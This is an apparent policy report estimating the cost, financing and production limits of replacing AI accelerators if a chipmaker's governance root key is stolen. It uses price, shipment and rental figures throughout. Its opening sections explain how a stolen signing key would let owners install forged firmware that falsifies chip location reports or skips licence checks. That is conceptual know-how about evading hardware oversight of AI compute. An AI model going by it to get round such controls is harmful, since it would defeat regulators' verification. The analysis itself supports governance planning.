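# The cost and financing of replacing AI accelerators after a governance key is compromised

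## Why a stolen chip key could force owners to replace hardware

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for the computations that train and run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest AI developers use them in large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer training on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Few companies make such chips, and chips can't be copied as software can, so researchers and legislators have come to see the hardware as a place to enforce rules on AI.

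A governance mechanism is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that reports or limits where the chip runs and what it does. Some of the mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues describe only report information, such as how much computation a training run took, which accelerators worked together on it, or what country a chip is in. Others, such as offline licensing, enforce limits by letting a chip compute only while it holds a valid licence.

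An AI chip's governance mechanism relies on a cryptographic key to distinguish genuine firmware or licences from forgeries. If someone steals the key and the chipmaker cannot change it remotely, the mechanism can no longer be trusted on any accelerator that depends on that key. Restoring trust could then mean replacing hundreds of thousands of chips that otherwise work.

### How a chip checks a signature

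The chipmaker can digitally sign any file with its private key, *sk*, and publishes the matching public key, *pk*. Anyone with *pk* can check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one from *pk* alone. During manufacture, the chipmaker writes a fingerprint of the public key, *h* = *H*(*pk*), into the silicon. *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number that in practice no other file shares. The fingerprint is stored either in fuses, which the factory blows permanently, or in read-only memory built into the circuit.

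When the chip starts, it goes through a fixed routine:

1. The boot code, which also sits in read-only memory, takes the public key supplied with the firmware and computes its hash. If the result differs from *h*, the chip halts.
2. The boot code checks the signature *s* on the firmware *m*, that is, whether Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) comes out true. If it does not, the chip halts.
3. Otherwise the firmware starts, and checks the next layer of software in the same way.

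Engineers call this secure boot, and the key at the top of the chain is the root key. In most designs, the root key signs only a few subordinate keys, which sign the routine firmware releases, so the private half of the root key can stay locked away. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat secure boot as the prerequisite for on-chip verification, because firmware constrains everything the chip does afterwards. The chip's vendor normally approves the firmware. Licences can work on the same principle. Baker and colleagues describe chips that throttle their own performance unless they periodically receive a digital signature confirming compliance.

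### What a theft changes, and for whom

Stealing the root key means copying *sk*, since the public half was never secret. A signature made with the copy passes the second check just as the chipmaker's would, and the chip has no other way to distinguish the two. The thief could sign firmware that falsifies the chip's location report or omits the licence check, and every chip carrying *h* would accept it as genuine. Where licences trace back to the same key, the thief could issue those too.

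Altered firmware still has to be installed on the machines, and the owner is best placed to install it. The mechanism therefore no longer constrains the owners it was meant for, those who might not want its limits. It also becomes useless as evidence about other owners. A chip's firmware produces the answer to an inspector's remote query, and the inspector can no longer be sure whose firmware it is. An owner who has changed nothing cannot prove it remotely, so the doubt covers every accelerator that depends on the compromised key, whoever owns it.

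An accelerator with a compromised root key still trains models and serves customers as fast as before. Its owner therefore has little reason of their own to answer a recall, unlike a driver with faulty brakes. The owner would spend money and lose computing time by surrendering the chip, while the benefit would go to the regulator or the public.

Signature checks also protect owners. They keep an intruder's firmware off the machine, and they underpin Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that lets a customer run a program on someone else's chip without exposing the data. A cloud company that sells this service would have a commercial reason to want a trustworthy key again. That reason would be much weaker for a company that uses its accelerators only for its own models, in its own facilities.

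### The remedies, cheapest first

The cheapest remedy is to replace the key and keep the hardware. If the thief took only a subordinate key, the chipmaker can use the intact root key to sign a replacement and send out firmware that rejects the old one. If the thief took the root key, the chipmaker can still switch the fleet remotely to a spare, but only if it wrote the spare key's fingerprint into the chips at manufacture, kept the spare's private half somewhere the thief did not reach, and built in a way to retire the first key permanently. Baker and colleagues say only that a related use of key revocation, to move the power of approval from a vendor to an outside verifier, may be feasible.

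Even if chips have a spare key, switching to it remotely works only on chips that receive the update. An owner who prefers the old key can decline the update, and a chip already running altered firmware could falsely report that it had switched. Remote switching therefore works for owners who cooperate, but someone has to inspect the remaining chips in person.

Replacing a separate part comes next in cost. Some designs put the governance mechanism outside the accelerator, in a security chip on the same board or in the network card that links one server to the others. If the compromised key lives only there, a technician can replace the part and leave the accelerator in place. This is enough as long as the accelerator cannot do useful large-scale work without the part. Otherwise the owner could bypass it.

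If the fingerprint is in the accelerator itself, replacing neighbouring parts won't change it. A data-center GPU shares a sealed package with its memory, and that package is soldered down, so the smallest part a technician can practically replace is the board or module that carries it. A new board is enough if the chipmaker can still supply one that fits the existing server and holds a new fingerprint. If the fingerprint is stored in fuses, the factory can make the same chip again and blow a different pattern, but if it is part of the read-only memory, the chipmaker has to change the circuit layout first.

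The most expensive remedy is to replace the whole rack. Nvidia sells its NVL72 systems as complete racks of 72 GPUs, with processors, switches and cooling designed to work together. An owner would have to replace the whole rack if the chipmaker no longer made a board that fit, or if other chips in the rack also depended on the compromised key. The second case is plausible. Baker and colleagues note that their concerns about AI chip security apply equally to the other high-performance chips in the same cluster, especially the central processors.

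A theft therefore forces owners to replace accelerators only if the stolen key is the root key, the root of trust is in the accelerator, the chip has no usable spare key, and the regulator has no acceptable way to do the on-chip mechanism's job from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data passing between accelerators, and sensors that measure power use. Some versions of both could be fitted to existing chips even if nobody trusts the chips' own security. If such devices worked well, a regulator could abandon the on-chip mechanism and leave the accelerators in place. However, Baker and colleagues expect that owners could circumvent them until research and infrastructure make substantial progress, and the strongest version of the data-intercepting device needs redesigned hardware next to the chip.

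### Flawed chips and stolen keys

The literature already discusses replacing accelerators to restore trust in them. Baker and colleagues argue that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Vendors trade security for performance and faster releases, and rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Comparable features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and hardware roots of trust. However, breaking the secure boot of an up-to-date iPhone, once common, is no longer possible with publicly known methods. Vendors can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in the hardware or in firmware held in read-only memory.

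From this they conclude that on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable design flaws "absent major effort (up to replacing millions of insecure AI chips)". A footnote illustrates the cost with 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 by one estimate. At $30,000 each, the GPUs alone would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough, and suggest that replacement could come later, after states have begun with methods that are easier to put in place.

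Baker and colleagues' argument concerns insecure chip designs, but even a well-designed chip's key can be stolen through a burglary or a bribe at the chipmaker's offices. A stolen key is easier to fix in one respect, because the replacement chips may only need the same design with a new fingerprint, whereas replacing a flawed chip does no good until someone has designed a better one. But a theft can happen without warning and affect the whole fleet at once, while insecure chips could be replaced on a timetable.

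### Where the law stood in December 2026

American legislators were by then close to requiring a mild form of governance mechanism. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced AI chips carry a means of tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them, to stop smuggling to China. In early December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House had passed its own version of the defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the text of the negotiated version was still to come and both chambers still had to vote on it. Eastland noted that the defense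 bill has passed every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, gives a fair idea of what the Act would involve, though the final text may differ. A "chip security mechanism" could be a periodic on-site audit, an attestation by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a signal that the chip exchanges with a trusted server to establish its location. The Commerce Secretary would not have to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. It is less clear whether these clauses also forbid the Secretary to go further. The text allows time to "verify or repair" a mechanism that fails to confirm a chip's location, but does not specify who would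 pay if the repair required new hardware.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, though never in writing, that they could do it ("yeah, of course we can do this"). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

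Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It said the tool covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs. The tool is a program on the server that reads data from the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides a cryptographic attestation that the components are authentic, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program only reads data, so it cannot limit what a chip does. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs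 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

Neither the Act nor Fleet Intelligence would create much need for mass hardware replacement after a key theft. Forged location reports would be a serious problem for export officials, but the June text expressly allows an on-site audit in place of a report.

The Chip Security Act would let officials learn where a chip is but not disable it, and Representative Bill Foster wants to close that gap. He will propose a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's summary of an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters earlier described his plan for rules that would keep chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. An inspector's visit would be a poor substitute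 for a licence check, because the check has to work every time the chip starts.

As far as public reporting shows, no government yet requires licensing that relies on a key fixed in accelerators. Forcing owners to replace a fleet would first require a law that Foster has not yet introduced, or an international agreement with similar demands. Whether replacement could be avoided would depend on choices the chipmaker makes much earlier, when designing and manufacturing the hardware, above all whether to give each chip a spare key.

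## The price of the replacement hardware

The replacement cost depends most on how many chips carry the same root key fingerprint, which the chipmaker also decides at the factory. It could start using a new root key with every production batch, with every product generation, or never. With fewer keys, the chipmaker has less to guard and fewer signatures to make for each firmware release, but a stolen key affects more chips.

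### How many chips could share one key

Quarterly shipment estimates from the research institute Epoch AI add up to about 3.6 million of Nvidia's H100 and closely related H200 chips by the end of 2024. If a single governance key had covered that whole generation, its compromise would have cast doubt on all of them at once.

Because a vendor's chips vary widely in performance, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that AI models tolerate well) divided by the H100's. A Blackwell GPU counts for about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia made over 60% of that, so a single key for everything it sold could cover more than 12 million. If installation takes three months, about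 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. Replacing the rest, which were not yet in service, would not interrupt anyone's work.

Newer counts are hard to find. Even the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, stop at December 2025. The stock tripled during 2025, and in May Epoch AI expected it to grow another two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring it to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

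Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which run the largest data centers) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

The 71% figure is too high for a stolen Nvidia key, though, because it includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. The same five companies account for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI's customer breakdown. Nearly half of the chips to be replaced would therefore belong to neoclouds, AI developers and other buyers, many of them with far less cash. If a TPU key were stolen, Google would pay almost the whole bill.

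A fleet of 500,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs is a convenient base case. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that Blackwell Ultra, also sold as the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue at the start of 2026. At 72 GPUs to a rack, the fleet fills about 6,944 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks. It amounts to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the stock at the end of 2025. This is a modest assumption, because Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At that rate, a key would have to stay in use for only about six weeks to cover this many chips.

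### What goes into the bill

For a fleet of any size:

hardware cost = *N* × *P* + *A* − *V*

- *N* is the number of units replaced. A unit can be a GPU, a board or a rack, as long as the price is for the same thing.
- *P* is what the owner pays for one unit today, which may be far from what the old one cost.
- *A* covers removal, shipping, installation and destruction.
- *V* is the value recovered from the old equipment.

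To replace a rack, a crew has to drain the cooling loop, disconnect the rack, truck it away, install and test the new one, and destroy the old chips in front of a witness. Published prices for this work, *A*, are hard to find, so an allowance of $40,000 to $200,000 per rack, or 1 to 5% of the price of a GB300 rack, is a guess. But even the top of that range adds only $1.4 billion to the base case.

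*V* is probably small too. A used accelerator can be worth a great deal, but reselling one with a compromised key would defeat the purpose of the recall. Compensating the owner would move the cost to somebody else without reducing it. That leaves the other parts of each rack, which cost perhaps $1.5 million when new. If owners recovered a quarter of that, *V* would be $2.6 billion. If the processors and switches also depend on the stolen key, *V* is close to zero.

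### Four prices for one fleet

For *P*, this report has to rely on analysts' estimates. Morgan Stanley puts a GB300 NVL72 rack at about $4 million and its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at about $7.8 million for the largest customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. In June 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein added up the cost of the Vera Rubin rack's parts and estimated $9.1 million, as reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein also puts the new rack's peak 8-bit rating at 2,520 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second), 3.5 times the 720 petaFLOPS of a Blackwell rack.

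A rough estimate for the GPUs alone is $2.5 million per rack, or about $35,000 per GPU. This is between the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses for an H100 and the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley gives for a Rubin GPU. It is also close to the price Google reportedly paid in a 2024 order for 400,000 units of an earlier Blackwell product, which was about $15 billion, or $37,500 each.

No costing of such a replacement seems to have been published, so the totals here are plain arithmetic on these prices, before *A* and *V*:

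| What the owners buy | Racks | Price per rack | Total | Peak capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New GPUs for the existing racks | 6,944 | $2.5 million | $17 billion | unchanged |
| The same GB300 racks again | 6,944 | $4 million | $28 billion | unchanged |
| As many Vera Rubin racks | 6,944 | $7.8 million | $54 billion | 3.5 times |
| Vera Rubin racks of equal capacity | 1,984 | $7.8–9.1 million | $15–18 billion | unchanged |

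Replacing only the GPU boards, where that is enough, costs $10 billion less than buying the GB300 racks again, because the processors, switches, cooling and cabinets stay in place.

Most of the $54 billion would pay for an upgrade. Owners would end up with 3.5 times the computing capacity they lost, so it would be strange to count the full amount as a cost of the theft. Replacing only the lost capacity would take 1,984 Vera Rubin racks. Each petaFLOPS costs $3,100 to $3,600 in a Vera Rubin rack, compared with about $5,600 in a GB300 rack. Those 1,984 racks would therefore cost about as much as new GPUs for the old racks, and much less than new racks of the old model.

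All of this assumes that the Vera Rubin price holds, which memory prices make doubtful. Bernstein expected the price of the fast memory mounted beside each GPU to rise from about $16.60 a gigabyte in mid-2026 to about $53 in 2027, which by itself would add about $750,000 to the cost of a rack. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that BofA, which assumed $18.40 a gigabyte, estimated only about $6 million per rack. At $6 million per rack, equal capacity would cost $12 billion. Smaller owners would probably pay more than any of these figures suggest, since Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers get their Nvidia chips below the average price.

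### Why equal capacity is hard to pin down

The lowest total depends on the ratio of 3.5, which compares peak ratings. A peak rating is the number of operations a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data or for another chip. Real workloads fall short of this peak by different amounts, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its H100-equivalents as an imperfect proxy.

Nvidia's claims for the new rack show how much the ratio can vary. On its technical blog, Nvidia claims up to 4 times better training performance than Blackwell. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's July 2026 claim that, for inference (the work of answering users' requests), Vera Rubin produces about 10 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per megawatt. Since the new rack also draws more power, that would make it worth nearly 17 old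 ones. About 415 new racks could then replace those in the base case, for a little over $3 billion. But regulators should not plan around the inference figure, because it comes from the vendor and applies to work that suits the product.

Memory requirements can push the cost back up. By BofA's figures, a Vera Rubin rack holds only 1.5 times as much fast memory as a rack of standard Blackwell GPUs, and its advantage over Blackwell Ultra is smaller. An owner whose models fill the memory of the old racks would lose more than half of it by accepting 1,984 new racks for 6,944 old ones. That owner would need more new racks, which would raise the bill towards the $54 billion. A scheme that replaces "equal capacity" would have to define how capacity is measured, and owners would argue for whichever measure favours their own workload.

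### Whether the old buildings can take the new racks

A Vera Rubin rack is rated at 220 kilowatts, while Bernstein's figures for a one-gigawatt data center imply about 130 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack. The racks in the equal-capacity purchase would therefore need about 440 megawatts, compared with about 910 megawatts for those in the old fleet, so the sites as a whole would have spare power and cooling.

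The difficulty is at the individual rack, where cables and coolant pipes sized for 130 kilowatts can't serve 220 without new work. An owner with two-thirds of the floor empty could, however, combine the supplies of neighbouring positions. The cabinet should fit, since Tom's Hardware notes that Vera Rubin uses the same type of chassis as its predecessor. Nvidia also advertises that its racks share "the same power, cooling, and mechanical envelopes", but that appears to describe racks within the Vera Rubin family, so it is weak evidence that they would suit halls built for Blackwell. Halls with air-cooled H100 servers would be harder to adapt, because the NVL72 racks need liquid cooling.

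The cost of a refit is uncertain, but it is capped by the cost of building new facilities. Bernstein puts land, buildings, power and cooling at about $15 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, building from scratch for 1,984 racks would cost about $8 billion, and adapting existing halls should cost a fraction of that.

Owners who replaced each old rack with a Vera Rubin rack would need about 610 megawatts more power for the racks alone. Including site overhead, they would need nearly 800 megawatts of new data centers. These would cost about $12 billion, raising the total from $54 billion to $66 billion.

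### Cash paid and value lost

These are all cash bills, and the owner's economic loss is usually smaller. Suppose an owner would have replaced a set of chips in two years anyway. If the key is stolen, the owner buys the new chips now instead of in two years, so the loss is two years of use from the old chips.

In the simplest version, a chip gives the same service every year of a useful life of *L* years. If it has to go at age *a*, the owner loses a share of the replacement bill equal to (*L* − *a*)/*L*. With a bill of $17 billion, which is the price of the GPUs alone and also about the middle of the range for Vera Rubin racks of equal capacity, the loss comes to:

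| Age of the chips | Useful life 3 years | Useful life 6 years | Useful life 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $11.3 billion | $14.2 billion | $14.9 billion |
| 3 years | nothing | $8.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 5 years | nothing | $2.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

The owner's accounts would show a different figure again. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes four values that are often confused: what the company paid for a chip, what the chip will earn in the company's own business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing capability would cost today. Accountants start from the purchase price. If the owner bought the GB300 racks for $28 billion and spreads that cost evenly over six years, half of it is still on the books after three. The owner would write off $14 billion, spend $17 billion on replacements, and be $8.5 billion worse off. Two sides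 negotiating compensation could therefore each use an honest figure and still differ by billions of dollars.

The simple version leaves out the falling cost of computing. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the same capacity should cost less than half as much after three years, and the total replacement bill should shrink as a fleet ages. But falling costs also make the next three years of computing worth more than the three after that, so the share lost becomes (1 − *q*^(*L*−*a*))/(1 − *q*^*L*), where *q* is 1/1.3. For three-year-old chips with a six-year life, the share rises from half under the simple version to just over two-thirds.

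Prices did not fall in 2026 as they usually do. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns one of the largest fleets, said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). He has an interest in saying so, but the rise in rental prices supports his claim. While prices are not falling, an owner forced to give up old chips loses more than either formula gives, even before counting any idle time.

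### How long an accelerator lasts

The choice between three, six and eight years is disputed because it also affects the profit that technology companies report. The investor Michael Burry argues that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, and that writing them off over five or six hides costs. He estimates the hidden depreciation at $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. The companies also disagree with each other. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, while Amazon shortened its own from six years to five.

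The physical evidence is mostly against Burry. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from Delta, an American research cluster with 448 of Nvidia's A100s and 608 H100s. Technicians replaced six cards in all, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, so it is little guide to how the cards hold up as they age, but nothing in these records suggests that the chips wear out in three years.

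Zeoli also lists when the big cloud companies withdrew older models. Google withdrew its last P100s nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft withdrew its V100s eight years after launch. These figures are upper limits on the chips' ages, and many of the chips must have been younger because cloud companies keep buying a model for some time after its launch.

Burry's better argument is that even a chip that works perfectly is worth scrapping if a new one does the same job for less than the old one costs in electricity and floor space. Bernstein's analysts say that when computing is scarce, operators run old GPUs for as long as they can and put new ones in new buildings. If they can't get power for new buildings, they may have to switch off old GPUs to make room. Computing is still scarce. In late 2026 CoreWeave had sold nearly all its capacity and had orders into 2027, even as investors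 doubted how much value the neoclouds' chips would keep, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google晶片版圖再下一城！Meta傳接近敲定數百億美元租約 包下TPU大單*.

Six years seems a fair working assumption in such a market, though it is at the top of the three-to-six-year range that Epoch AI considers likely. If demand collapsed, three years could be right.

The dispute over how long chips last matters less if a theft happens soon than if it happens later. The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so most of it is new, and Blackwell Ultra chips are newer still. An owner of one-year-old chips loses the equivalent of two-thirds of the replacement bill if Burry is right and seven-eighths if the chips last eight years. Once a fleet is three years old, the loss could be anything from zero to $10.6 billion.

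### Smaller and larger fleets

The hardware bill grows in proportion to the number of chips:

| Fleet | GPUs alone | Same racks again | As many Vera Rubin racks | Equal capacity in Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.8 billion | $3.1–3.6 billion |
| 500,000 | $17 billion | $28 billion | $54 billion | $15–18 billion |
| 1 million | $35 billion | $56 billion | $108 billion | $31–36 billion |

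Epoch AI estimates that global spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Buying equal capacity in the base case would cost less than 2% of one year's spending.

Older accelerators are cheaper to replace than their original price suggests. A Rubin GPU has nearly nine times the H100's peak rating, so complete Vera Rubin racks with the capacity of 4 million H100s would cost about $50 to $58 billion. Baker and colleagues priced those H100s at $120 billion. Replacing all the AI accelerators Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 with Vera Rubin racks of equal capacity would cost roughly $150 to $170 billion.

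The total cost depends most on how many chips share one key. It differs tenfold between the smallest and largest fleets in the table, and by much more if one key covers a whole generation of chips. The second-largest factor is what owners are entitled to, since replacing rack for rack costs 3.5 times as much as replacing capacity for capacity.

A Vera Rubin rack may cost anywhere from $6 million to $9.1 million, but this range only moves the equal-capacity bill for the base case between $12 billion and $18 billion. If the new rack did the work of 2.5 old ones instead of 3.5, the bill would be about $22 billion. Removal, shipping and destruction add very little. Changing the chipmaker's root key every few months could therefore save more than any bargaining over hardware prices, provided that the keys were stored separately so that a thief who got one did not get the others.

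## Production limits, lost computing time and the pace of replacement

These totals apply if owners can buy replacement hardware as soon as they need it. In November 2026 Nvidia's customers still wanted more than it could make, so an owner whose chips depend on a stolen key would probably have to wait. In the meantime, the owner could either turn the old chips off and lose computing time, or keep running them with a governance mechanism that nobody can trust.

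### From discovery to a running chip

The chipmaker first has to find out what the thief took and how, or a thief could take the new key the same way. It then generates a new key pair and puts its fingerprint into chips. How long that takes depends on where the chip stores the fingerprint.

Changing the fingerprint is fairly easy if it is stored in fuses, because even chips already on the production line can take the new one if the factory has not yet blown their fuses. If the fingerprint is in read-only memory, engineers have to check the changed layout and have the foundry make at least one new mask (the stencil used to print a layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer). Chips already printed with the old version of a changed layer cannot be used as replacements.

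After that, both kinds of chip go through the same steps. A packaging plant bonds the GPU to stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, that sit beside it. Other factories mount the package on a board, build the boards into racks and test them. The owner then connects the racks to power, cooling and the network, and tests them again.

Published durations are hard to find for any step except the last, bringing the racks into production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia says that hyperscalers did this with Vera Rubin racks in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation. Hyperscalers are the most experienced buyers, and the claim comes from the vendor, so smaller owners might well need longer.

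The quickest source of trustworthy chips may be a product that already uses a different key. If the stolen key covers only Blackwell Ultra, Vera Rubin racks can replace the affected ones without a new design or key. If the chipmaker changes keys with every production batch, newer Blackwell Ultra chips will also work. In either case, owners would wait only for delivery and installation. A chipmaker that uses one key for everything it sells has no unaffected chips in stock, and its finished but unsold chips need replacing too.

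### The order against Nvidia's output

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Buying the base case's GB300 racks again would cost $28 billion, equal to 26% of that revenue and 31% of the previous quarter's $89 billion.

Nvidia would hardly give a quarter of its output to one recall. If it set aside a tenth, or about $10.8 billion a quarter, the order would take this long to fill:

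| What the owners buy | Total | Share of one quarter's data-center revenue | Time to fill with a tenth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New GPUs for the existing racks | $17 billion | 16% | 5 months |
| The same GB300 racks again | $28 billion | 26% | 8 months |
| As many Vera Rubin racks | $54 billion | 50% | 15 months |
| Vera Rubin racks of equal capacity | $15–18 billion | 14–17% | 4–5 months |

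Revenue is a rough guide to production capacity because it covers a mix of products. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, which is at most about 2,560 racks at $7.8 million each. The equal-capacity purchase needs 1,984 racks, so an order placed that quarter would have taken more than three-quarters of the racks Nvidia shipped. That share should fall quickly as production grows. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter and growth of about 75% in the fiscal year after that.

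Much of the capacity for that growth is already under contract. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and it attributed most of the increase to multiyear memory agreements. It also announced new suppliers of advanced packaging and of substrates, the layered bases on which packaged chips sit. These commitments would help in a recall because Nvidia could redirect capacity it has already reserved, but the replacement chips would come out of other customers' deliveries.

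### Memory, prices and the buyers who wait

High-bandwidth memory is the hardest component to get more of. Every replacement GPU needs new memory because the old stacks are sealed in the same package as the old chip. A Vera Rubin rack carries about 20 terabytes, according to reported Bernstein estimates, so 1,984 racks would need about 41,000 terabytes. Replacing each old rack with a new one would take 3.5 times as much.

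Bernstein also warns that a shortage of LPDDR, the memory that serves the rack's central processors, could hold back Vera Rubin shipments. It estimates that each rack contains about $800,000 worth of LPDDR. Nvidia might ship racks with less of it and let customers add more later. In a recall, that could get chips with an uncompromised key into service sooner, though some workloads would run poorly at first. An owner who needs only new GPUs avoids this shortage if the old central processors and their memory stay in place.

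A replacement order placed after a recall would also not get Nvidia's old prices. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted, and it plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. It has not announced the size of the increase, but it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to rise by about one percentage point from its low of 71–72%. If costs stayed the same, that would require an average price increase of only about 4%, or $0.7 billion on a $17 billion order. Rising memory costs could add much more.

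The recall alone would probably not raise prices much if owners spread their purchases out. $17 billion is about 3% of Nvidia's annual sales at the rate it forecasts for the next quarter. Trying to buy everything within one quarter could raise prices more.

The shortage showed signs of easing by late November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, citing The Information, reports that several server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stocks of GPU servers. These servers would shorten the wait for replacements only if their chips do not depend on the stolen key.

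### What an idle accelerator costs

The cost of switching chips off is:

lost output = *n* × *h* × *v*

- *n* is the number of chips idle.
- *h* is the number of hours each one is idle.
- *v* is the net value of an hour's work by one chip, after subtracting costs that stop when the chip does.

Rent is the best available measure of *v*, even for an owner who never rents out a chip, because the owner could have rented it out. But rents vary greatly with contract length. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract in July 2026, and at about $4.00 on a fixed-price six-year contract. They also describe a guarantee under which Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips if no one else will. In their example, which they place at the low end, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour over six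 years.

Short-term prices rose further in the autumn. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November, from an index run by the startup Liquid Compute. The price was $7.72 at the end of October and $4.55 a year earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $10.85 for the same week but doesn't name the index it used.

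For the 500,000 chips in the base case, these rents come to:

| Rent per chip-hour | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.36 (Nvidia's guarantee) | $28 million | $0.8 billion | $10.3 billion |
| $4.00 (six-year contract) | $48 million | $1.4 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $6.75 (one-year contract) | $81 million | $2.4 billion | $29.6 billion |
| $7.19 (late November index) | $86 million | $2.6 billion | $31.5 billion |
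| $10.85 (implied price) | $130 million | $3.9 billion | $47.5 billion |

The $4 rate understates the cost of an early shutdown. A six-year price averages today's high rents with the lower ones that the owner and customer expect later, and an early shutdown would remove the expensive hours. An owner with a six-year contract would lose only $4 an hour, but the customer would have to rent a substitute at the current rate, if one were available. Substitutes were often unavailable in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU.

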